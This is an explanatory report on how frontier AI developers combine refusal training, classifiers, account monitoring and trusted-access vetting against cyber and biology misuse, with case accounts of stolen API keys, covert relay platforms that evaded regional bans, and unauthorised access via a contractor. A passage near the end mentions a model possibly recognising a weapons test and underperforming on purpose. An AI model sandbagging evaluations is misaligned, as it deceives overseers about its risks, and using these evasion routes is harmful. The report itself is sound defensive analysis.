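An attacker can spread requests across accounts, so developers also look for signs that accounts are linked. Anthropic says operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba used thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities into their own models. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to another. Anthropic therefore tries to trace such accounts to an organisation and act against all of them together.

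A change in an account's behaviour can also reveal a stolen API key, a secret code that lets a program use a model at the key owner's expense. The thief's requests come through a legitimate customer's account, and may look suspicious only when compared with that customer's usual activity.

### From a flag to a ban

The process usually begins with an automated flag. By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the business conversations it retains from its most capable models. A flag can give a small group of approved reviewers access, and a log they can't alter records each time they use it. Anthropic may also require proof of identity after some signs of abuse, such as use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that don't provide it.

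OpenAI also combines automated systems with human reviewers, Gizmodo reported, and says it focuses more on patterns of behaviour than on isolated exchanges. Reviewers can identify false alarms by looking at the surrounding activity, which might show that an alarming request came from a novelist or a security class.

If the reviewers confirm serious misuse, the company bans the account and any others it can link to the same operator. It may also pass information to other AI companies, the victims or the authorities, which Anthropic and OpenAI both say they do where appropriate. Anthropic also uses what it learns to improve its classifiers and automated detection.

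Some investigations start with an outside tip. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a Cambodia-based group that used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling scams and to impersonate police. OpenAI investigated after receiving a lead from WhatsApp, and later shared more evidence with industry partners and authorities. Outside tips are useful because criminals seldom stay on one service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may also use several AI models at different stages, so each developer sees only part of the operation.

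These reports give little idea of how common misuse is. OpenAI (2025) said it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, and Anthropic says it chose its 2026 cases because they were notable or new, not typical.

### What Anthropic caught, and how late

In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to study how the chikungunya virus spreads and evades the immune system. They planned to do this at a military research institute through gain-of-function research, which alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties. Such work could help with vaccines or make the virus more dangerous.

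The classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the request, but Anthropic investigated anyway. It found a platform that gave dozens of life-science researchers covert access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer service. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks, and notified the authorities and other affected AI companies.

The operator returned within days. The platform's users kept reaching Claude through partners with zero data retention, meaning the provider discards prompts and answers after processing them. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit some of its written results. The classifier had stopped the most sensitive requests, and monitoring had exposed the network behind them, but neither kept the researchers away from Claude for long. Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists intended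 harm.

Anthropic took longer to find a second biology case, in which a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers on stronger models had confined the researcher to two weaker ones, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimated that these gave limited uplift, mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

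In cybersecurity, a delay of weeks does much more harm. Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. In a separate campaign, a French-speaking hacktivist (a politically motivated hacker) worked for a month using only stolen keys. They targeted 42 organisations, got inside at least 14, and took between 12 and 26 gigabytes of data, including records of political donors. Anthropic disrupted both operations only after the thefts had happened.

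Monitoring has little time to prevent such attacks. One of the ShinyHunters break-ins went from a single stolen credential to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Biological projects are slow enough that a two-week investigation may still stop one. An investigation that slow can limit a long cyber campaign, but only a fast automated response could stop a three-hour break-in.

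### Thirty days of data

A company can't compare today's requests with last week's if it has deleted last week's. Many business customers had negotiated zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* acknowledges that the existing safety checks for these customers judge each interaction individually.

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days. The change affected businesses with zero retention, since consumer accounts already had a retention period. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Anthropic says it doesn't use the data to train Claude.

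Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* pointed out that the retention rule overrode zero-retention agreements customers had already negotiated, and that customers could not use these models without accepting it. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing their data would conflict with privacy rules, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. A promise not to train on the data doesn't answer this objection, because a law firm may have a duty to control who can read a client's documents, whatever the reader plans to do with them.

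Anthropic replied that some attacks become visible only across many requests. It had expected the rule to be unpopular, and said in an August risk report that the rule could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't do the same. The chikungunya case supports Anthropic's argument, since the platform had used a zero-retention service to hide what its users were doing. But the rule covers only Fable and Mythos models. Apart from one case of copying a model's abilities, all the misuse in Anthropic's September report involved older or smaller models, on which eligible customers could still have zero retention. The rule was meant to guard against what Anthropic's strongest models might make possible, and it left open the gap that these operators had used.

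In September 2026, Anthropic offered a compromise in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the customer can keep the data in its own cloud storage, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this traffic for signs of cyber or biological misuse and stolen credentials. If they find any, they alert the customer's security staff, and nobody at Anthropic reads the conversations. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported in late November that the system had reached public beta and that its alerts contain neither prompts nor responses. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the monitoring.

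This works well if the customer is the victim, for example because a thief has its API key or an employee is misusing the model. It works less well if the customer is complicit, because a company that secretly resells access to banned users, for example, would receive the warning about its own conduct and could ignore it. Anthropic limits the system to eligible organisations and still runs its real-time classifiers, but the human reviewer now works for the organisation under review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* also notes that customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves.

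OpenAI's alternative, Private Safety Processing, sends OpenAI a narrow safety signal without exposing the conversation. OpenAI could therefore learn that a customer's account looked suspicious even if the customer wanted to hide it, but its staff would have less evidence than if they could read the messages. OpenAI began testing the system with early customers in August 2026.

Anthropic kept its retention rule, despite CX Today's headline. Its *Covered Models* still listed 30 days as the default in November. But eligible businesses were temporarily exempt during the move to the new system, so for them Anthropic had given up the monitoring across requests that it had called essential in August.

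### Do the layers fail together?

Anthropic calls its combination of imperfect safeguards "defense in depth". The combination gives less protection if the same attacks get past several layers.

Suppose two layers each stop 90% of attacks. Of 1,000 attacks, 100 get past the first. If the layers fail independently, the second stops 90 of those and 10 succeed, or 1% of the original total. But if half the attacks that beat the first layer also beat the second, 50 succeed, or 5%. In general:

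share that succeeds = share that beats layer 1 × share of those that also beats layer 2

The second layer's overall score of 90% can therefore be misleading. Its value depends on how well it handles the attacks that reach it, and in the second case it stops only half of them.

Layers can fail together without sharing a technical flaw, because some attacks are better than others. For example, 800 of the 1,000 attacks might be crude enough for every layer to stop, while each layer has an even chance of stopping each of the other 200, which are skilful. Each layer then misses 100 attacks, so it stops 90% overall. But 50 of the skilful attacks get past both layers, which gives the 5% result even though the layers' chances of stopping any given attack are independent. A third layer of the same quality would leave 25 successes, or 2.5%. If all three layers failed independently across all attacks,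 only one in 1,000 would succeed.

Tests of Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers provide some evidence about real layers. If most of the attacks that succeeded with the classifiers also succeeded without them, the classifiers stopped about 95% of the synthetic jailbreaks that had got past refusal training. By the same reasoning, about one in seven of the human red teamers' prompts that got past the model also got past the input classifier, and a quarter of those also got past the output classifier.

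The classifiers added protection that refusal training lacked. The figures don't show that the layers were independent. Showing that would also require knowing how often the classifiers caught attacks the model had already refused. The figures also come from attacks prepared in advance, not from live attackers. Anthropic's later work found that a probe and a separate classifier make partly different mistakes, but both judge the content of an exchange.

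The 2026 cases suggest that safeguard layers tend to fail together when they depend on the same information. Refusal training and classifiers both missed the dating fraud because both assessed conversations one at a time, and each conversation seemed ordinary. Better versions of either would still have had trouble catching it.

When layers use different information, one can stop activity that another allows. In two other cases, researchers used Claude to work on venoms and toxins. The biology classifier let most of the work through by design, because it targets known biological weapons and this research could also lead to medicines. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for evading its regional restrictions, without needing to decide whether the science was dangerous.

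But monitoring partly depends on the classifiers. The chikungunya investigation began when a classifier blocked a request, and it might never have happened if the request had got through. Threat reports can't show how often misuse gets past both, since they include only the operations that somebody caught.

Stolen credentials are another weakness that monitoring and trusted access share. Monitoring compares activity with what the developer knows about an account, and trusted access depends on the account belonging to the person or organisation the developer checked. A thief with a vetted customer's key would start with that customer's permissions and good reputation. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model through any that had access. It stole several providers' API keys from one company, but every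 attempt to reach the model failed.

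## How does trusted access decide who faces fewer restrictions?

Developers decide whose restrictions to loosen by checking facts that don't appear in a request: who someone is, where they work, what work they do, and how well they protect their account. These checks can make misuse rarer and easier to trace, but they can't establish what a person intends.

### Controlled access, then unequal access

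The idea is older than the programmes. In *Structured Access* (2022), the AI governance researcher Toby Shevlane argued that developers have options between publishing a model and keeping it private. They can let people use it through a controlled interface that limits what users can do and prevents them from copying or altering the model. Hosted chatbots work roughly this way, but a developer can offer a chatbot to everyone on the same terms.

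Differential access means giving some users more access than others. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, applied this idea to cybersecurity, proposing that defenders get better access to powerful capabilities than attackers. That advantage may not last. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a partnership for securing critical software. It expected similar capabilities to spread before long, possibly to people not committed to using them safely, and wanted defenders to start work before then.

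### OpenAI's cyber programme

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI launched a pilot of Trusted Access for Cyber alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. The company acknowledged that its restrictions had hindered legitimate users. The pilot reduced those obstacles for people who verified their identity, but OpenAI still prohibited stealing data, making malware and testing systems without permission. Researchers who needed an even more permissive model could ask to join an invitation-only programme.

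In April OpenAI added several new tiers and reserved for the highest one GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on vulnerability research. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, starting with vetted vendors, organisations and researchers. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 participants, including large banks and security companies. Five, among them JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, were also launch partners in Glasswing.

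OpenAI introduced the name Daybreak in May. Users could then use ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with looser safeguards for verified defensive work, or GPT-5.5-Cyber, which CyberScoop described as a more permissive version for jobs such as authorised penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission). In August OpenAI reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and made a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only in Red, as McCann reported in *OpenAI Expands Daybreak With GPT-5.6-Cyber as Autonomous Threats Grow* (2026).

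Blue covers defensive work such as analysing malware, reviewing code and checking that a patch works. Red adds penetration testing and exploit development. Individuals can normally apply only for Blue. They must be adults with a paid plan, verify their identity, and register a physical security key, which is much harder to steal remotely than a password. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October 2026 to meet these requirements. Businesses can apply for Red, but they need further approval to use the newest cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber.

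Blue lifts fewer restrictions than its description suggests. By late 2026, approval reduced refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on Astra or the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. On those last four models, an independent researcher who had passed every check faced the same safeguards as a user OpenAI had not vetted. OpenAI said it was working on extending the looser rules for Astra to Blue members.

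### Anthropic's partners and applicants

Anthropic began with a list of partners. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more organisations on 2 June, based in over 15 countries and including some in power, water and healthcare. A successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and Anthropic estimated that an attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people.

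That standard measures how badly an organisation needs protection, but it is little help in judging whether someone there might misuse the model. A company that supplies software to 100 million people has a reputation to lose, which helps, but Anthropic also needed to keep the model secure inside each partner, so the new organisations had to meet its security requirements before they got access.

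Partners moved to Mythos 5 in June, though a US government order soon interrupted their access. Other security teams could apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which at first loosened safeguards only on the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic announced that the programme now covered Mythos 5.1 and had three tiers:

- Defense Access is for individuals and organisations. It covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real. Anthropic aims to decide within two days.
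- Red Team Access is for organisations that carry out authorised attacks or develop exploits. The target is two weeks, although high demand has made reviews slower.
- Specialized Access is for organisations that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and transfers between banks. Anthropic reviews every application with the US government.

Applicants need more evidence for the higher tiers. An individual seeking Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's in-house red team must document its security programme, name its leader, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It must also show professional certifications, public work or a redacted test report. A small testing firm without industry accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified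 testers, and provide proof of recent work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and usually won't accept a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot.

The table sets out the main cyber programmes. The Glasswing column describes the partnership as of June 2026, and the other two give the rules as of late 2026.

| | OpenAI Daybreak | Anthropic Cyber Verification Program | Anthropic Project Glasswing |
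|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Individuals (Blue); organisations (Blue and Red) | Individuals (Defense Access); organisations (all tiers) | Partners chosen for the importance of their software or services |
| What the company checks | Identity, intended use and account security, with stronger checks for Red | Identity or business registration, security work and account security, plus proof of testing work for higher tiers | Likely effects of an attack on the partner; security requirements |
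| What access unlocks | Fewer refusals on some general models (Blue); cyber models and exploit development (Red) | Defensive work on Mythos models, then exploit development, then tests of critical systems | Mythos Preview, later Mythos 5 with cyber safeguards lifted |
| What stays off limits | Malicious or unauthorised activity; resale; some requests that safeguards still block | Mass data destruction, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, stated malicious intent | Areas outside cyber that Mythos 5's other safeguards cover |
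| Monitoring | Other safeguards continue; approval doesn't include zero data retention | Data retention, with exemptions for some organisations | 30-day retention for Mythos 5 |
| Number with access | Thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces (September 2026) | Total not stated; up to 75 users per organisation for Red Team and 25 for Specialized | About 50 organisations, with about 150 more announced |

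### A broad programme or a short list

OpenAI defends broad access by arguing that every security team needs good tools. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at the company, told reporters in April that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. In September, OpenAI committed $1 billion in subsidised access, training and other support, with priority for organisations such as water systems, community banks and local governments (*Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, 2026). Many of these organisations protect ageing systems with few staff, and most would not appear on a list of the world's most important software companies.

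Anthropic argued that Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting flaws to release widely. On 2 June it said that it didn't have safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of such a model's cyber abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that had them. Fable 5, released a week later, had strong safeguards, but they were so broad that the release did little to help security professionals.

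A short list can also protect people who aren't on it. If a partner repairs a flaw in a widely used operating system, the small water company benefits once it installs the update, as does everyone else who installs it. By June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. But the water company may also run old or custom-built software that no partner examines, and it would need its own access, or outside help, to find the flaws in that software.

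The numbers alone don't show which company was more cautious, because OpenAI and Anthropic were deciding about different models, and a company with a more dangerous model has more reason to limit access. Anthropic also never meant its list to stay short. In June it expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need the most advanced cyber tools.

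By October the two companies' rules looked much more alike. Both verified individuals for defensive work and generally reserved exploit development for approved organisations. Anthropic had become more generous in one respect, because individuals with Defense Access could use its Mythos models with looser safeguards, while OpenAI's individual members still faced standard safeguards on Astra.

### Access to results instead of the model

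A developer can also give people the model's results without letting them use the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that direct access is the riskiest kind because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm. Someone who receives only a list of suggested patches cannot ask the model for an exploit.

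In August Anthropic began using Mythos 5 to run scans in Claude Security, a product that checks a customer's code for flaws. It is also working with security companies that want to build Mythos into their own products. Under the October rules, a company can apply to offer a defensive product if its customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. OpenAI has a similar network and announced more than 35 partner products and services in September.

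This lets the developer vet one product maker instead of thousands of customers, but the dual-use problem remains. Claude Security is meant for code the customer owns, so its safety partly depends on customers respecting that limit.

### Biology programmes

In cybersecurity, a developer can ask whether a system's owner has agreed to a test. No one's permission can make an experiment with a virus safe, so biology programmes depend more on a researcher's institution and how well it supervises research and controls dangerous materials.

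OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls and the intended use. Its models give approved institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but still don't help with weapons.

OpenAI also has an access tier that lets vetted organisations use its general models for biology. Applicants must propose research that fits their institution's mission. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* also requires them to promise that they have a channel for reporting misconduct, controls against insider threats, and a named person who oversees access. They must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if they suspect misuse or unauthorised access. These requirements are sensible, but most are promises the customer makes about itself, though OpenAI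 can ask for more documents and a false statement would breach the contract.

OpenAI first offered GPT-Rosalind, its most capable biology model, to selected business customers in April 2026. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* listed the drug companies Amgen and Moderna among them. OpenAI limited access to organisations that do legitimate research, work to improve human health, and have strong security controls.

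OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes two later extensions of trusted access. OpenAI pays for access for trusted developers who build defences against biological threats, such as Fourth Eon Biosecurity, which screens DNA orders for dangerous sequences. It also gives access to selected US government and allied partners with public health or biodefence missions. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory is studying how such AI tools could help scientists choose better candidates for medical countermeasures.

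Anthropic moved more slowly, announcing plans for a biology programme in June and enrolling its first participants by 27 August. Its Life Sciences Verification Program, developed with the US government, gives approved professionals a version of Mythos 5.1 with safeguards adapted to research and development. Other safeguards remain, so approval in biology doesn't unlock exploit development. Approval in cyber likewise leaves the biology safeguards in place.

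| | OpenAI special access | OpenAI Trusted Access for Biology Research | OpenAI GPT-Rosalind | Anthropic Life Sciences Verification Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who can join | Selected institutions with a service agreement | Organisations | Qualified businesses, research teams, and selected government and allied partners | Life science professionals |
| What the company checks | Biosafety, security and intended use | Identity, affiliation, research purpose and promised insider controls | Research purpose, public benefit, security and governance | Detailed criteria not stated at launch |
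| What access unlocks | More detailed dual-use answers | General models for approved biology work | A specialised biology model | Mythos 5.1 for professional research |
| What stays off limits | Weaponisation and other acute risks | Anything outside the approved uses | Uses outside approved missions | Areas covered by all other safeguards |
| Monitoring | Close monitoring for abuse | The customer oversees access and reports incidents within 24 hours | Access management and security controls | 30-day retention by default for Mythos models |
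| Number with access | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated; early users include Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute | Not stated; first participants enrolled by August 2026 |

### How the wrong person can get access

OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that the company's checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". An applicant could use false credentials, for example, or a real company could describe an attack as an authorised test. Requirements such as a year-old business registration make a false identity take longer and cost more to build. They are less of an obstacle to a government, which can run a real company for years or recruit a qualified tester who already works at one.

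Anyone using a stolen account bypasses these checks. Anthropic requires Defense Access organisations to replace API keys at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys from them. Red Team and Specialized members can't use API keys on Anthropic's own developer platform. A seven-day limit would have cut short the ShinyHunters campaign that ran for three weeks on one stolen key, but it would not have stopped the three-hour break-in.

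An approved customer could also sell access. OpenAI and Anthropic prohibit this, but a reseller can hide its users for a while, as the covert platform that gave life scientists access to Claude did. In the higher tiers, Anthropic's limit of 75 or 25 users makes resale harder to conceal. If an organisation exceeds the limit on Anthropic's developer platform, all its workspaces lose the special access until it removes the extra users.

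The best-documented failure involved someone who already worked in the supply chain. On 21 April 2026, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked for a contractor to Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026), and the group reportedly still had access when the story came out. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

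Better vetting of Glasswing's partners would not have kept this group out, because its members never applied for access. Restricting access to Mythos Preview also depended on the security of Anthropic's contractors and its roughly 50 partners. A large partner may have thousands of employees, so the number of approved organisations is a poor measure of how many people could misuse a model.

Some people will have a legitimate purpose when they apply but a different one a year later. A laboratory approved for vaccine research might take a contract to make a virus spread more easily, or a penetration tester might start attacking companies that never hired them. OpenAI requires its biology customers to report changes to the information they supplied, but someone who wants to hide a change can choose not to report it. Anthropic can withdraw cyber access, but it has to notice the misuse first.

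Misuse is harder to notice once someone has approval, because many of the usual warning signs become routine. Exploit development, for example, is suspicious from an ordinary account but is everyday work for a penetration tester. Anthropic relies on the tester's organisation to confirm that the target's owner agreed to the test. Monitoring can still detect a login from an unusual place or a sudden change in a tester's targets.

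Anthropic also lets organisations exempt from its data retention rule use the Cyber Verification Program for internal work with zero retention. These organisations get looser cyber safeguards, but Anthropic has no records to check for patterns of misuse, so more depends on the original decision to trust them. OpenAI requires customers who use GPT-6 Cyber with zero retention to set up Private Safety Processing, so it still receives some warning of misuse.

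### What evidence would show that vetting works?

A low rate of misuse among approved users would not be enough to show that vetting works. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 50 of them are attackers. A developer that approved everyone could still truthfully report that hardly any approved users had misused the model, because 99.5% of them would be honest.

Now suppose its checks reject 90% of the attackers and 10% of the honest applicants. The developer approves 8,960 people, of whom five are attackers. The proportion of attackers falls from one in 200 to about one in 1,800, but the checks also reject 995 honest people. The five approved attackers get a more permissive model than they could use without approval. Whether this is a good result depends on how much more harm the attackers can do with that model and how much harm the 8,955 honest users can prevent with it.

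A developer could estimate how often it approves people it should reject by hiring testers to apply with false identities and counting how many are approved. Some testers should have real qualifications but state a false purpose, because a check that catches forged documents may miss a dishonest professional. Independent reviewers could estimate how often the developer rejects legitimate applicants by examining a sample of rejected applications.

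Comparing approved users with rejected applicants would be less informative, because rejected applicants never receive the more permissive model and nobody can observe what they would have done with it. Comparing approved users with ordinary users has a similar problem, since security professionals make more suspicious-looking requests even when all their work is legal. Investigators would have to work equally hard to confirm misuse in both groups, and count the harm as well as the number of cases.

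OpenAI and Anthropic do not give either kind of error rate in their accounts of these programmes. They report how many organisations have joined and how many flaws defenders have found, which is good evidence that approved users do useful work. OpenAI also gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to US and UK government evaluators in April, but asked them to examine the model's abilities and safeguards, not whether an attacker could get approved.

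## Which developers use this design, and what lies outside it?

Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced the design for biology in 2025 and extended it to cybersecurity in 2026. By October 2026, Google was describing the same four layers for its Gemini 4 models. Open-weight models lie outside the design because anyone who downloads one can run it without the developer's classifiers, monitoring or access tiers.

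### Biology came first

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a set of safeguards it calls AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Under the company's policy, a model needs these safeguards once it can significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical background to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that Opus 4 had this capability, but could no longer rule it out. Opus 4 had clearly beaten its predecessor on the relevant tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried before. Anthropic also wanted practice with the safeguards before it needed them.

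The most important addition was the classifiers, which at first covered only biological weapons. Anthropic was worried about people who would need a model's help many times over a long project, so it didn't design the classifiers to stop someone from getting a single well-known fact, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent.

Anthropic also added slower checks that run after the user has received an answer. They can't block that answer, but they can use more computation than the live classifiers and be more accurate. Anthropic uses them to find jailbreaks that got through and harmless requests that the classifiers blocked. The company also pays outside researchers who report universal jailbreaks, and works with firms that watch forums and black markets for them. When a new jailbreak turns up, a language model writes many variations of it and Anthropic trains a classifier on them, aiming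 to finish within days or weeks.

ASL-3 already included a small version of trusted access. An organisation could get exemptions from some classifier blocks if it had an established relationship with Anthropic, basic security measures and a record of following the usage policy. Anthropic could turn the classifiers back on if it suspected misuse.

The other half of ASL-3 protects the model's parameters from theft, for example by limiting how fast data can leave Anthropic's systems and requiring two people to authorise some actions. All four layers depend on this protection, because a thief with a copy of the parameters could run the model as freely as an open-weight one.

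OpenAI followed on 17 July 2025 with ChatGPT agent. The company too acted as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says the company planned its safeguards around the stages of an attack. It worked with outside experts to look for steps that an attacker could not skip and where AI would help most. Its formal threshold concerned novices, but it also considered experts who might use the model to modify a known pathogen.

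OpenAI launched the agent with refusal training, a two-tier monitor on all its traffic, account bans, and measures against banned users who return under another account. The company was still building the trusted access programme at the time.

OpenAI also tested the refusal training separately from the other layers, which developers seldom do. On difficult prompts from red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, the agent responded safely 87.9% of the time without the monitor. OpenAI's o4-mini, an older model that it didn't class as High in biology, scored 77.9%. On a filtered set of risky prompts resembling real traffic, the agent scored 96.9% and o4-mini 90.5%. The other layers have to catch the agent's failures, which were about 12% on the first set and 3% on the second.

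### Cyber, and then Google

The companies extended the design to cyber misuse over the following year, when their models became good enough at finding and exploiting security flaws to worry them. The table lists the main launches.

| Date | Developer and model | Area | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Biology | Live classifiers, later checks, exemptions for vetted organisations |
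| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biology | Two-tier monitor and account enforcement |
| August 2025 | OpenAI, GPT-5 | Biology | High biology safeguards on a general model; safe completions |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber | Trusted access for people who verify their identity |
| April 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Cyber | Release limited to about 50 organisations |
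| June 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | Biology and cyber | Public release with fallback, a wide safety margin and 30-day data retention |
| October 2026 | Google, Gemini 4 Argon | Weapons and cyber | Public release after a period limited to partners |
| October 2026 | Google, Gemini 4 Carbon | Cyber | Cyber defenders get the model first |

Google released Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September and to the public on 13 October, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers model training, safeguards that operate while the model is in use, account enforcement after launch, and trusted access through the Fairwind Program. These closely match the four layers at Anthropic and OpenAI. Google may have used some of them on earlier models, so it adopted the design by October 2026 at the latest.

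Two weeks later, Google was more cautious with Gemini 4 Carbon. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) called it the company's strongest model and drew attention to its cybersecurity abilities. At launch, only cyber defenders could use it (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*). Anthropic had released Mythos Preview in much the same way in April.

### How much each developer has documented

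In the next table, "test results" means that the developer has published a measure of how well the layer works for at least one model. "Stated" means that the developer describes the layer and may report individual cases, but gives no rate of success or error. "Not checked" means that the company may or may not have the layer.

| Developer | Refusal training | Classifiers | Account monitoring | Trusted access |
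|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Test results | Test results | Stated, with case reports | Stated |
| OpenAI | Test results | Test results | Stated, with case reports | Stated |
| Google | Described; results not checked | Described; results not checked | Described; results not checked | Described; results not checked |
| xAI | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Meta | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
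| Microsoft | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |
| Amazon | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

The numbers for Anthropic and OpenAI are all in the first two columns. So even for the two companies that have published the most, there is much less public evidence about the layers that deal with people than about the layers that deal with text.

These questions apply to models from both Microsoft and Amazon. Microsoft has released a security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, which the news digest *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* presents as Microsoft's answer to the larger security models. Amazon published the weights of a large model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026.

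### Where the designs differ

Developers who use the four layers still have a lot of freedom over what to block. In 2025 Anthropic's classifiers blocked a narrow range of material on biological weapons. OpenAI was stricter with its agent, which it trained never to give detailed, practical help on dual-use biology. By June 2026 Anthropic was the stricter company because of Fable 5's near-total block on biology, which Anthropic eased in August. Which company is stricter therefore depends on the model and the month.

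After a flag, OpenAI's monitor blocks the answer, while Anthropic's Fable models usually fall back to an older one.

The vetted groups also differ in size. In September 2026, OpenAI's cyber programme had about ten times as many approved organisations and workspaces as Anthropic's Glasswing had partners in June, although Anthropic also takes applicants through a separate verification programme.

The companies' public views on misalignment differ in emphasis. Anthropic has long warned that a powerful model could have aims its developers never intended. OpenAI treats misalignment as a separate risk from misuse. Google's report on Argon has sections on misuse and a section on AI control, meaning measures that limit what a misbehaving model can do. Google also considers whether Argon might recognise a test of its weapons knowledge and deliberately do badly. A model that hid its abilities in testing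 could reach the public with weaker safeguards against misuse than it needed.

### What a download leaves behind

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests both open-weight models and closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that publishing a model's weights is irreversible, because the developer can't recall the copies.

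Refusal training is the only one of the four layers that stays in place when a model's weights are released, and it can be a weak barrier even before anyone tries to remove it. AISI met little resistance in its cyber tests of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but the testers easily got past those refusals. AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), later tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model helped with exploit development and offensive operations without refusing.

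*Kimi K3 weights are open* noted that Moonshot published K3's weights under a restrictive licence. A licence won't deter a ransomware gang, though it may influence a company that a lawsuit could harm.

There are still good reasons to publish weights. AISI points out that users can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to a particular task and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research also needs direct access to the weights. A law firm that can't let Anthropic store its clients' documents for 30 days could run such a model on its own machines. No outside company would then see the documents, but outside companies also can't see when someone misuses a model run this way.

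Government oversight has a similar gap. The White House's voluntary framework reviews some closed models for cyber risk but reportedly didn't cover open-weight ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer that intends to publish a model's weights can try to make the model less capable of harm, for example by filtering the training data so that the model learns less about a dangerous subject. Filtering should leave less of the dangerous ability for a user to unlock than refusal training does, since refusal training teaches a model to withhold an ability it has.

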